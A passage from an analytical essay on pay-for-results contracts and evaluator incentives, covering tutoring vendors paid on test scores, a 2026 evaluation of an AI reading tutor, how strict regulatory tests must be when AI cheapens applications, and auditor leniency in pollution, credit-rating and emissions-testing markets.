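Two-thirds of the maximum therefore depends on tests. The $420 bonus gives the vendor a reason to concentrate on pupils close to the proficiency mark. Extra sessions that would raise one pupil's chance of proficiency from 45 to 65 percent are worth $84 to the vendor, while sessions that would raise a much weaker pupil's chance from 2 to 5 percent are worth about $13. The larger growth bonuses help correct this, because a pupil can reach a growth target from a low starting point.

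In one period, from January to May, 42 percent of FEV Tutor's 451 pupils achieved at least the growth specified in the contract. Duval paid 57 percent of the possible performance fees and kept the rest, nearly $70,000. That implies possible fees of only about $360 per pupil, so the bonuses for that period must have been much smaller than those in the table.

Ector County, Texas, puts less of the vendor's fee at risk. It pays $25 for each session a pupil completes and raises this to $27.50 or more if the pupil makes over a year's growth on MAP, a commercial test. The rate drops to $22.50 if a pupil who had made gains falls below the 49th percentile, and to $21.25 below the 40th. For a pupil with 40 sessions, the fee might be $1,100 after a good year and $850 after a bad one. With only $250 at stake, the vendor has little reason to spend much on coaching for the test or on better teaching,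 as with the smaller success fee in the earlier example.

### Whether a target means anything

By 2025, vendors had achieved 56 percent of the outcomes in the Center's contracts, up from 50 percent in 2022. The increase doesn't show that tutoring worked better, since the targets may have changed and some pupils would have reached them without help.

That second problem can make results look much cheaper than they are. Suppose 35 of every 100 pupils would reach a growth target anyway, and 42 reach it with tutoring. A district that pays $530 for each of the 42 spends $22,260 on bonuses. Tutoring produced only seven extra successes, so each one costs the district $3,180 in bonuses.

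Vendors may also have a say in the targets. Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb (2025), in *Exploring the Potentials of Outcomes-Based Contracting*, interviewed leaders from nine districts and seven tutoring companies. The companies that liked these contracts were confident in their services and in their ability to set achievable goals with the districts. One company had reached 178 of its 185 targets, which could reflect excellent tutoring or easy targets. An easy growth target resembles the narrow patent claims described earlier, since the vendor gets paid without having to mislead anyone.

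### The 2026 evaluation

The first independent evaluation of these contracts came out in August 2026. Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation WestEd, studied eight districts in California, Florida, Mississippi and Texas that had adopted the contracts early. The Center commissioned the work.

Measuring the effect of the tutoring or software requires an estimate of how the pupils would have done without it. Comparing them with everyone else would be misleading, because districts give extra help to pupils who are behind. Following the same pupils over time can also mislead, since some scored low only because they had a bad day and would do better on the next test anyway.

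The researchers avoided both problems by using the districts' eligibility rules. If a district offers tutoring to pupils below the 40th percentile, pupils at the 39th and 41st percentiles are probably very similar, and equally likely to have had a bad day on the test. If those who qualified do better a year later than those who just missed out, tutoring is the likely reason. The method provides little evidence about pupils far below the cutoff, who may need help most.

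The method also works only if schools follow the rule, and many didn't. The researchers hoped to evaluate ten interventions but could analyse only four this way, according to KQED's *How Can Schools Ensure Their Vendors Deliver Results For Students?* Some schools filled empty places with stronger pupils, and some couldn't get eligible pupils to stay after school for tutoring. One district gave reading software to every first-grader with less than a perfect score on a kindergarten test.

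Of the four interventions, three raised achievement:

- An AI reading tutor helped second-graders. In one district the share who reached proficiency rose by 28 percentage points, according to Klein (2026), in *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* Older pupils who used it did no better than similar pupils who didn't.
- Literacy tutoring made pupils substantially more likely to reach their growth goals in reading.
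- Maths tutoring was followed by some strong gains, which the researchers attributed at least partly to the tutoring.

The fourth, an online tutoring programme, was supposed to last 25 weeks but ran for only about two months.

The success rate of three out of four is probably inflated. The researchers could analyse only the interventions where schools had kept to the eligibility rules, and those schools may have run the rest of the programme well too. Tutoring has often disappointed when districts expanded it. Barnum (2026), in *High-dosage tutoring was supposed to transform learning. What happened?*, describes the latest research as sobering, but not a reason to dismiss tutoring.

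Still, the result for second-graders is some of the most direct evidence about AI sold on outcome-based terms. Part of the vendor's pay was at stake, and its AI product produced a large improvement in a basic skill, at least as the test measured it. An effect found in only one age group is more likely to be due to chance than one found in all of them, but 28 points would be a large effect to arise by chance.

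### The contract or the coaching

The evaluation can't show that paying by results caused these gains. Pupils on one side of the cutoff received a service under an outcomes-based contract, and pupils on the other side didn't receive it at all, so the comparison measures the effect of the tutoring or software. Measuring the effect of the contract would require comparing the same product sold under an outcomes-based contract and for a flat fee.

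The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Third-party Evaluation Finds Outcomes Based Contracts Can Improve Student Outcomes* (2026) acknowledges that the evaluation didn't test what providers would have done for a flat fee, although its headline suggests otherwise and it quotes the Center's director as saying that the contracts "can have a causal impact on student outcomes". OEO's experiment had the same limitation, because it compared private firms on performance contracts with ordinary schools, not with the same firms on a flat fee.

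The Center also gave each district coaching and technical assistance worth roughly $80,000, as KQED reports. That is about an eighth of the value of the average contract. The coaches helped design the contracts, choose the measures, follow progress and fix problems. *What's in a Contract?* (Lu, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of supporting a district at $30,000, of which the district paid half. The Center is now trying versions of this support that cost under $10,000, which may show how much the coaching matters.

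Payment by results may have improved the service. Schools and vendors met regularly to go over the data, and staff made more effort to get pupils to sessions. The Center reports that 69 percent of pupils in its 2025 software contracts used the product as much as recommended, compared with an industry norm of 5 percent. These are the Center's own figures, and districts that sign such contracts are probably more committed than most. But a vendor that loses money when pupils don't turn up has a reason to care about attendance, which it can ignore under a flat fee.

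Vendors also take on risks they can't control. One told the researchers that it had to pay all the setup costs of a programme, even though the results, and therefore the vendor's income, depended on the district. If a teacher trained on the software leaves, the vendor may miss its targets. Some vendors reported losing money. Overall, districts spent about as much as under ordinary contracts, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site.

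### Which test decided the pay

If the researchers measured the gains with the same test that decided the vendor's pay, some of the improvement could be coaching for that test. Coaching is a less likely explanation if they used a different test.

The AI tutor's 28-point gain was on the state's reading assessment. The published summaries don't say which test triggered the vendor's payment, and districts use different ones. Duval uses the state exam for one of its bonuses, while Ector pays on MAP. If the vendor was paid on a separate test, the gain is good evidence that the children learned to read better. If it was paid on the state assessment, part of the gain might just be familiarity with that assessment.

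The literacy tutoring result needs more caution because the researchers measured it by whether pupils reached growth targets, and vendors under these contracts often earn their bonuses when pupils reach such targets.

Duval has also contracted for Amira, which IES (the research arm of the US Department of Education) describes as AI reading software. The Center reports that over 65 percent of the middle-school pupils who used it made learning gains on the state assessment. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have made gains anyway.

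Half of Ector's tutored pupils who had been below grade level on the state exam were at grade level or above a year later. Ector pays vendors based on a different test, MAP, so they had no direct financial reason to coach for the state exam. But the figure covers only pupils who received at least 20 hours of tutoring, who were probably more diligent than the rest, and some low scorers would have improved without tutoring.

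### Checking scores with a second test

The best-known study of score inflation, published in 1991 by Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard, examined a large school district under pressure to raise its scores on a commercial test. When the district switched to a different test, third-graders' maths scores fell by about half a school year. Over the next few years, scores climbed back to roughly where they had been.

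The researchers then gave the old test, which no longer counted for anything, to a sample of classes. Pupils did about half a school year worse on it than earlier pupils had when it counted. Teachers had apparently shifted their attention from the old test to the new one, so much of the recovery was specific to the new test. The pressure came from publicity and officials rather than from a vendor's fee, so the study applies to tutoring contracts only by analogy. A firm whose income depends on the score would probably respond more strongly.

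*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this line of research, objects that the evidence is thin and that the district and tests in this study are unidentified. The secrecy does make the study harder to check.

A similar gap appeared across Texas in the 1990s, when pupils improved much more on the state's own high-stakes test than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carries no consequences for schools. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, RAND researchers concluded that teaching to the test had inflated the state scores, especially for disadvantaged pupils. Part of their evidence came from 20 schools where poorer pupils, who usually score lower, did not do so on the state test. If the conclusion is right, it matters for tutoring contracts because most cover pupils who are behind.

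Education Next replies that the gap shouldn't be surprising, because the state test followed the Texas curriculum and the federal one didn't. Pupils who learned that curriculum well would improve more on the state test even if nobody coached them. The objection is fair, and it is a problem for any district that wants to check a vendor's results against a test written for another purpose.

A better second test would cover the same curriculum with questions in a different form. It wouldn't affect the vendor's pay, and the vendor wouldn't see it beforehand. The district could give it to a sample of pupils just above and just below the eligibility cutoff. If tutored pupils were ahead by ten points on the paid test and nine on the second, nearly all of the gain would be real learning, but if they were ahead by only two on the second, the district would mostly have paid for exam practice.

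## Regulatory clearance and how strict the test must be

A regulator can keep worthless products off the market without examining them by making an application cost more than their makers can expect to earn from it. If AI makes applications cheaper, the regulator may need a stricter test. The research on this is mostly theoretical and uses drug companies as its main example, so it applies to AI vendors only by analogy.

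### When a worthless product is worth filing

Suppose approval is worth *V* to a company, a full application costs *C*, and a worthless product passes with probability *α*. Filing for a worthless product pays if

*αV* > *C*

This is the vendor's selection rule seen from the regulator's side, where *α* is the false approval rate. The table shows what a company can expect from filing for a worthless product when approval is worth $50 million.

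| Cost of the application | *α* = 2.5% | *α* = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | Loses $750,000 | Loses $1.5 million |
| $500,000 | Gains $750,000 | Breaks even |

With *α* at 2.5 percent, the application brings in $1.25 million on average, so it loses money if it costs $2 million but makes a profit if it costs $500,000. At the lower cost, the regulator has to cut *α* to 1 percent to remove the profit.

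The number of worthless products approved changes abruptly with the cost of applying. If 1,000 companies have worthless products, none applies at a cost of $2 million, so the regulator approves none. At $500,000, they all apply and the regulator approves about 25, although the test is just as strict.

AI cuts the cost of writing an application much more than the cost of testing a product. Suppose $1.6 million of the $2 million is for writing and analysis and $400,000 is for laboratory tests. If AI reduces the cost of writing and analysis to $100,000, the total falls to $500,000. But a drug company that spends $50 million on trials and $2 million on paperwork would save at most 4 percent, because researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. The problem is therefore likely to be worse for products that need little new testing, such as medical devices that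 a company can get cleared by showing they are equivalent to one already on sale.

Trials may also get cheaper. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has proposed a pilot programme to evaluate how AI could improve early-phase trials. Companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the programme's objectives and set specific metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

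### A test that deters applicants

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, turned this condition into a rule for choosing *α*. In the model, a company knows how good its product is but the regulator doesn't. The regulator announces how it will decide, the company chooses whether to pay for a trial, and both see the result. Tetenov proves that the regulator can deter every company with a harmful product by setting *α* at *C*/*V* or just below it.

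The regulator in this model doesn't know how many bad products are out there, so it picks the test that does best in the worst case. If companies applied regardless of their chances, the only safe policy would be to approve nothing. Because applying costs money, the regulator can approve good products and still be safe. An earlier version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), defends planning for the worst case by arguing that anyone could invent thousands of useless education reforms. AI could invent such reforms even faster than people can.

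The theory also helps explain why regulators use such strict tests. Suppose a regulator ignores how companies respond and only weighs the harm of approving a bad treatment against the harm of rejecting a good one. Tetenov calculated that this regulator should use a 5 percent test only if it counts the first harm 102 times as heavily as the second. If it counts the first harm three times as heavily, it should use a 34 percent test. A low *α* is easier to justify as a way to discourage bad applications.

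Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimated the deterrent level of *α* for Phase III trials, the large final trials before a drug's approval. A trial cost an average of $119.2 million and approval was worth about $802 million, so a test with *α* below 14.9 percent would deter a company from testing a worthless drug. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the threshold is 2.7 percent. These estimates are rough. The $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which Tetenov used in place of profit because an earlier study had found that the two were about equal on average.

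This test still works when a company can make repeated attempts. If one trial loses money on average, ten trials lose ten times as much, provided the company pays the full cost each time. The vendor in the earlier example kept resubmitting bad work because each attempt cost it only $100.

The model assumes that the company cares only about its average profit and has no reputation to lose. It also assumes that the regulator knows *C* and *V*, which is a strong assumption because *V* depends on a product's future sales.

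### Letting companies choose their own test

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for a regulator that doesn't know *V*. The regulator offers a menu of licences, each of which caps the company's profit at an amount that depends on the trial result. The company picks a licence before running the trial. A menu is "incentive-aligned" if no licence on it lets a worthless product earn more than *C* on average.

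If an application costs $500,000, for example, the regulator could offer a choice of two licences. One lets the company earn up to $20 million if its product passes a 2.5 percent test, and the other up to $50 million if it passes a 1 percent test. Under either licence, a worthless product earns at most $500,000 on average, which is no more than the cost of applying, so its maker has no reason to apply. Suppose a good product could earn $50 million and would pass the first test 80 percent of the time and the second 68 percent of the time. Its maker expects $16 million from the easier test and $34 million from the stricter one, so it picks the stricter test. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the market to offer this choice.

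Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives the best worst-case result if and only if it is incentive-aligned. They also show that if the regulator offers every licence that meets this condition, a company with a good product will choose a pass-or-fail test with *α* equal to *C*/*V*, the same level as in Tetenov's rule.

The FDA doesn't cap profits, so Bates and colleagues also checked whether its existing standards deter companies from seeking approval for drugs that don't work. They calculated a company's expected profit or loss from putting a placebo through trials costing $50 million, under three simplified versions of those standards.

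| What the drug has to achieve | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| A stronger result in one trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

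The two-trial standard deters placebos unless the drug would be extraordinarily profitable. The loosest standard fails to deter them at $10 billion, but the FDA is usually stricter than that. Bates and colleagues cite an exception, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

These figures probably exaggerate the temptation. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they left out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, the regulator's other checks, and insurers' reluctance to pay much for a doubtful drug. The Cancer Letter objects to a similar calculation because drugs normally have to get through earlier trials first. A company might start with 400 ineffective drugs, lose 360 of them in Phase II at $5 million each, and spend $880 million on Phase III trials for the other 40 to get one approved by luck. That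 drug would have to earn well over $2.5 billion to cover these costs. *C* should therefore include the cost of reaching the final test as well as the cost of taking it.

Deterrence is harder in practice because companies seldom know that a product is worthless, and one with a small chance of working is much more tempting to file. Suppose a product with a 5 percent chance of being good faces the $2 million application and the 2.5 percent test. If good products pass 80 percent of the time, this one passes 6.4 percent of the time and is worth $3.2 million to file. Of such products that pass, 37 percent are worthless. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers this uncertainty and recommends setting *α* strictly below *C*/*V*.

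### Who decides when there is enough evidence

A company can also gain by choosing when to stop its research. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a company that pays for research and shares the results with an evaluator. Neither the company nor the evaluator knows at the start whether the product is good. The company gains the same amount from approval either way, and it can't lie about its results.

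Suppose 30 of a company's 100 drugs work, and the evaluator will approve any drug that is at least 60 percent likely to work. If research is free and the company decides when to apply, it stops testing a drug as soon as the evidence puts its chance of working at 60 percent, before further results can lower it. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company wins approval for 50 drugs without making any false statements. All 30 good drugs get through, but so do 20 of the 70 bad ones. If the evaluator could insist on more research, it would approve only the 30 good drugs.

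American drug law has moved towards giving the evaluator this power. Early in the twentieth century, companies could decide when to start selling a drug. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data to the FDA. The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more evidence, and after the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law let it set standards before research began.

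Evaluator control can do more harm than good when research is expensive. Because the company bears the whole cost, it gives up too early on drugs whose first results are disappointing, and a higher standard makes it give up even sooner. Henry and Ottaviani prove that above a certain research cost, society does better if the company decides when to apply. They also find that an evaluator who can commit to a standard in advance should usually make it more lenient than the one it would otherwise apply, so that the company continues its research. The case for evaluator control becomes stronger if AI makes evidence much cheaper to produce, but not if it only makes paperwork cheaper.

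Stopping early also distorts ordinary statistical tests. A test's stated *α* normally assumes that the company fixed the size of its trial beforehand. A company that checks the results every week and stops when they look good has many more chances to pass by luck.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the licences of Bates and colleagues to adaptive experiments. It uses a running score for the evidence, designed so that a worthless product has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a score of *a*. The regulator can then reward a company in stages. For a $10 million trial, it could let the company earn $100 million when the score first reaches 20 and another $500 million if it reaches 100. A worthless product would earn at most $5 million on average from each stage, whenever the company chose to stop, so its expected earnings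 would not exceed the cost of the trial. A regulator could grant limited approval on early results this way and widen it later.

### Choosing which results to submit

Running one trial and choosing among its results is cheaper than hiding a failed trial and paying for another. A company could look at ten different symptoms, or ten groups of patients, and submit the best result. If the ten results are independent and each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, a worthless product has a 22 percent chance of at least one success from a single trial. With approval worth $50 million, filing is now worth about $11 million. AI makes it easy to run thousands of such analyses, so it could raise *α* as well as lower *C*. A regulator can prevent much of this by making the company name its main outcome before the trial starts.

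*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants playing a researcher could use private information to choose a favourable sample and so win an evaluator's approval. These participants behaved much as theory predicted and benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, but the evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from the predictions. Because the experiment studied people in a game, it can't show how often drug or device companies manipulate samples.

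Companies can also choose how large a trial to run. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that, in its model, a company whose product is worse than what is already available always runs the smallest trial allowed. A larger trial would cost more, and its result would depend less on luck. A minimum trial size therefore helps deter such companies, because it stops them from reducing *C* by running a smaller trial.

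### AI at the FDA

Both the FDA and the companies it regulates now use AI. The FDA's *FDA and Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that manufacturers increasingly use AI to develop drugs and medical devices. (Under a presidential order, federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) It's less clear how many applications AI has written, or how much it has saved the companies that filed them.

FDA staff have an AI tool called Elsa, which can write and summarise reports. In December 2025 the agency announced plans to use AI agents in premarket reviews and inspections (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The FDA's reported uses of AI rose by 148 percent between 2024 and 2025. But the commissioner who championed the technology and the chief AI officer have both left, and it is uncertain how fast the plans will go ahead.

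Faster reviews don't necessarily mean a lower *α*. A tool that compared every claim in an application with the trial data would make selective evidence easier to catch, but one that only summarised the company's account might hide it, especially from a reviewer with no time to read the original.

FDA reviewers may be short of time. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before. Patent examiners approve more applications when they have less time. If FDA reviewers do too, *α* could be rising while AI makes applications cheaper.

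### If the vendor is paid on clearance

It is unknown whether regulatory consultants or AI vendors charge fees that depend on clearance, but the condition *αV* > *C* shows what such a fee would change.

Suppose a client with a worthless product pays $400,000 for laboratory tests, and an AI vendor spends $100,000 writing the application in return for a fee on clearance. If approval is worth $50 million to the client and the chance of success is 2.5 percent, any fee between $4 million and $34 million earns both of them a profit on average. When writing the application cost $1.6 million, the vendor would have needed a fee above $64 million. That is more than the approval was worth, so no fee could have satisfied both.

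The success fee therefore only divides the gain from filing a worthless product between the company and the vendor. It doesn't make an unprofitable filing profitable. But it may lead more companies to file. A small firm might not risk $500,000 on a one-in-40 chance, even if the gamble pays on average. The fee cuts the firm's stake to $400,000, and the vendor can spread the rest of the risk over its other clients.

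### Good products that a stricter test rejects

Tightening the test from 2.5 to 1 percent also lowers a good product's chance of passing. Under the usual statistical assumptions, an 80 percent chance falls to about 68 percent, so the regulator rejects about 32 good products in 100 instead of 20. The company could get back to 80 percent by recruiting about 28 percent more patients, but the trial would cost more.

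Companies would drop some good products before testing them. Suppose a drug for a rare disease needs $50 million of trials and would earn $70 million if approved. With an 80 percent chance of passing, its expected earnings are $56 million and the company runs the trials, but with a 68 percent chance they fall to about $48 million and the company drops the drug. Hossain and colleagues count such products among the regulator's mistakes, along with the good products it rejects. In their model, a threshold of 5 percent fits the median revenues in three major drug categories well.

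*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) weighs the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. For terminal illnesses with no existing treatment, such as pancreatic cancer, it puts the best threshold at 27.9 percent, far more lenient than the standard 2.5 percent.

Bates and colleagues object that a later version of this analysis ignores how companies would respond. With a 27.9 percent chance of passing, a worthless drug whose trials cost $50 million would be worth filing if approval brought in more than about $180 million. Dying patients may reasonably accept a higher risk that a drug doesn't work, but a lenient test could also attract many more ineffective drugs.

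In Tetenov's model, making the test stricter than *C*/*V* has no benefit, because a test at that level already deters submissions of worthless products. A regulator with some idea of how many products are bad should be slightly more lenient, accepting a few that are a little worse than nothing to approve more good ones.

The regulator could also raise the cost of applying, *C*, instead of lowering the false-positive rate, *α*. If an application already costs $500,000, adding a filing fee of just over $750,000 would deter companies with worthless products while keeping *α* at the original 2.5 percent. A company with a good product would lose less by paying this fee than it would under the stricter test, which would cost it about $6 million on average by making approval less likely. The fee could still keep out good products with small markets, and it might give the regulator a financial interest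 in attracting applications, which the next section discusses.

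## When the evaluator also gains from approving

A regulator that charges $750,000 to read an application gets the money whether or not it approves the product, so the fee alone gives it no reason to be lenient. The fee does give it a reason if applicants can go to another evaluator instead. Patent examiners and exam markers make mistakes, but the people they assess can't choose them. Factories, car owners and banks have often been able to choose who checks them, and researchers have measured some of the results.

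All the good evidence comes from markets without AI vendors, where people do the checking, so it applies to AI vendors only by analogy. One dispute from 2026 concerns AI software, but it rests on allegations that the company denies.

### Shopping, repeat business and bribes

Shopping for an evaluator can get bad work approved even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a client submits bad work to three evaluators and publishes only the best result. If the evaluators judge independently, this works as well as three attempts with a single evaluator, which raised the approval rate for bad work from 30 to 66 percent in the earlier example. A client who already knows which evaluator is lenient may need only one attempt.

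Repeat business gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient. Suppose a client is worth $10,000 a year in profit, and a rejection raises the chance that the client leaves by 30 percentage points. Rejecting bad work then costs the evaluator $3,000 a year on average. If a false approval has a 1 in 100 chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $300,000 to outweigh one year's loss. The client doesn't need to threaten or offer anything, because both sides know the client can leave.

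A stricter test makes it harder to persuade an evaluator to approve bad work, but it makes bribing the evaluator for approval more attractive. In the earlier example, a vendor with a $2,000 success fee had a 30 percent chance of getting bad work approved, so it could pay up to $1,400 to make approval certain without lowering its expected profit. If the evaluator cut its false approval rate to 5 percent, the vendor could pay up to $1,900.

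### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly pollution audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. A factory that didn't submit a report could lose its water and electricity.

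As safeguards, the court limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator ban firms that filed false reports. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

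*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a reform that the researchers tested with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories around two large cities into two groups, and one group kept the old system for 2009 and 2010. In the other group, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund, regardless of what the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

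Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings across all pollutants.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

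If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, the false approval rate was about 65 percent under the old system and 14 percent under the new one. Auditors under the old system also reported a suspiciously high share of soot and dust readings, 73 percent, as just under the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it). In repeat checks, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit.

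Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories under the reform, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. The higher fee alone doesn't explain the change either, because the researchers estimate that taking proper measurements cost an auditor who had been skipping them about $520 more per audit, while the reform paid only about $420 more.

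The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every reformed factory got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the pay for accuracy began, which suggests this pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could file a false report and still keep the higher fee. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them work, even with repeat checks.

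Factories responded by polluting less, though air pollution barely changed. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For the organic matter in waste water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

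The share of readings within the limit didn't rise significantly, because nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator was lenient towards small violations. The regulator closed factories, cut off their power or threatened to do so in under 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 percent of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

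### Credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investment banks sold bonds backed by thousands of home loans, and investors relied on credit rating agencies to judge how safe the bonds were. The bank chose which agency would provide the final rating and typically paid only that agency, according to *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), a press release from New York's attorney general reproduced by Mondo Visione. The agencies reviewed the loans and discussed the design of the bonds for free, so a bank could get preview ratings from several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating.

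The rating agency was thus an evaluator paid a success fee, and it depended on the same few banks for future business. In 2017 Moody's, one of the three main agencies, settled claims over its ratings for nearly $864 million. According to the Justice Department, Moody's acknowledged the conflicts of interest in letting a bond's seller choose who rates it. National Mortgage Professional's *Moody's Pays $864M to Settle RMBS and CDO Ratings Charges* quotes a warning in a 2007 internal memo that "our ratings are 4 notches off", which can be the difference between a low A rating and junk.

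Many ratings from those years were wrong because the agencies, like almost everyone else, misjudged the housing market. A better test of the effect of pay compares two ratings of the same company. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a constant gap, but wouldn't obviously explain one that grew with the money involved. Competition doesn't seem to have helped. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports Becker and Milbourn's (2011) finding that ratings went up when a third agency entered the market.

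In June 2008 the three agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their reviews of these mortgage bonds whether or not the bank chose their rating. They also agreed to disclose every bond that a bank submitted for an initial review, so investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency but not used its rating.

Disclosure could greatly change how investors judge a bond. Suppose half of all bonds are good, and each agency approves 90 percent of good bonds and 30 percent of bad ones, like the evaluator in the earlier example. If banks always ask three agencies and publish one favourable rating, 60 percent of the bonds with such a rating are good. If investors learn that the other two agencies would have refused it, the chance that the bond is good drops to 6 percent. The agreed disclosures were weaker evidence than a known refusal, because a bank might have dropped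 an agency over its price.

Under the new fees, an agency no longer directly lost money by giving a poor rating, but the bank still chose which agencies to ask next time. Critics said so at the time. Rhode, in *Talk is cheap*, reports doubts that the deal addressed the root problem, which was that agencies are paid for their ratings at all.

### Emissions tests

Car owners in New York State choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price of the test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett and colleagues studied the market), so garages can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less.

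A garage earns much more from repairs than from tests. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of that was gross profit. On average, 42 percent of cars came back to the same garage for the next year's test, and a failed test made an owner 11 percent less likely to return. If the garage also loses the repairs of every owner who leaves, failing a car like this costs it about $50 in the following year, several times the price of the cheaper test. (Failing the car can also bring in some immediate repair work, but the owner may take the car elsewhere.)

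Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the car's model, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93 percent, so for each extra rival, a garage passed a little over 1 percent of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

The effect is small, but it appears where garages stood to gain from cheating. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, didn't become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Among garages open to the public, the effect was concentrated in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, which were easier to cheat on. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer just before a test, but this also resets some indicators,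 which stay unset until the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators on the 1996 to 2000 cars but only one on newer cars.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, using over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. The government there decides how many stations each area has, and about half of the areas studied had only one. When a new station opened, the full-inspection pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose by about 5 points from 90 percent, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Pass rates started rising at least six months before the new station opened, as if existing stations were already building a reputation for leniency.

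The New York effect may be small because most garages there already had competitors. In Chile, a station's first rival made by far the biggest difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they too found almost no effect, even though emissions readings there clustered suspiciously just below the limits.

Their model explains why two stations might both cheat even though both would earn more if neither did. In a made-up example, two stations share 1,000 cars and earn $20 on each. A station that cheats by passing every car risks losing its licence, which costs it $4 per car on average. If only one station cheats, it attracts 650 cars. The table shows what a station earns.

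| | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Station is honest | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Station cheats | $10,400 | $8,000 |

Each station does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with $8,000 instead of $10,000. A single owner of both stations would gain no customers by cheating, so they would stay honest. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend that companies bid for the right to be the only operator in an area. They estimate that the current system raises vehicle emissions by 31 percent in Santiago and 19 percent elsewhere, compared with one operator per area.

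They also found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent in areas where a new station opened. But the government usually added stations where the number of vehicles was growing, so more traffic might explain some of the increase. A monopoly might also work less well in New York, because a garage that sells repairs and has no rivals could profit by failing good cars.

### Journal editors who sell acceptances

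Paper mills sell research papers, or authorship of them, to people who need publications. For Better Science (2025), a blog about research fraud, describes one mill's customers as Chinese doctors desperate for promotion. If a mill is paid only when a journal accepts the paper, it has a pay-for-approval contract with the customer.

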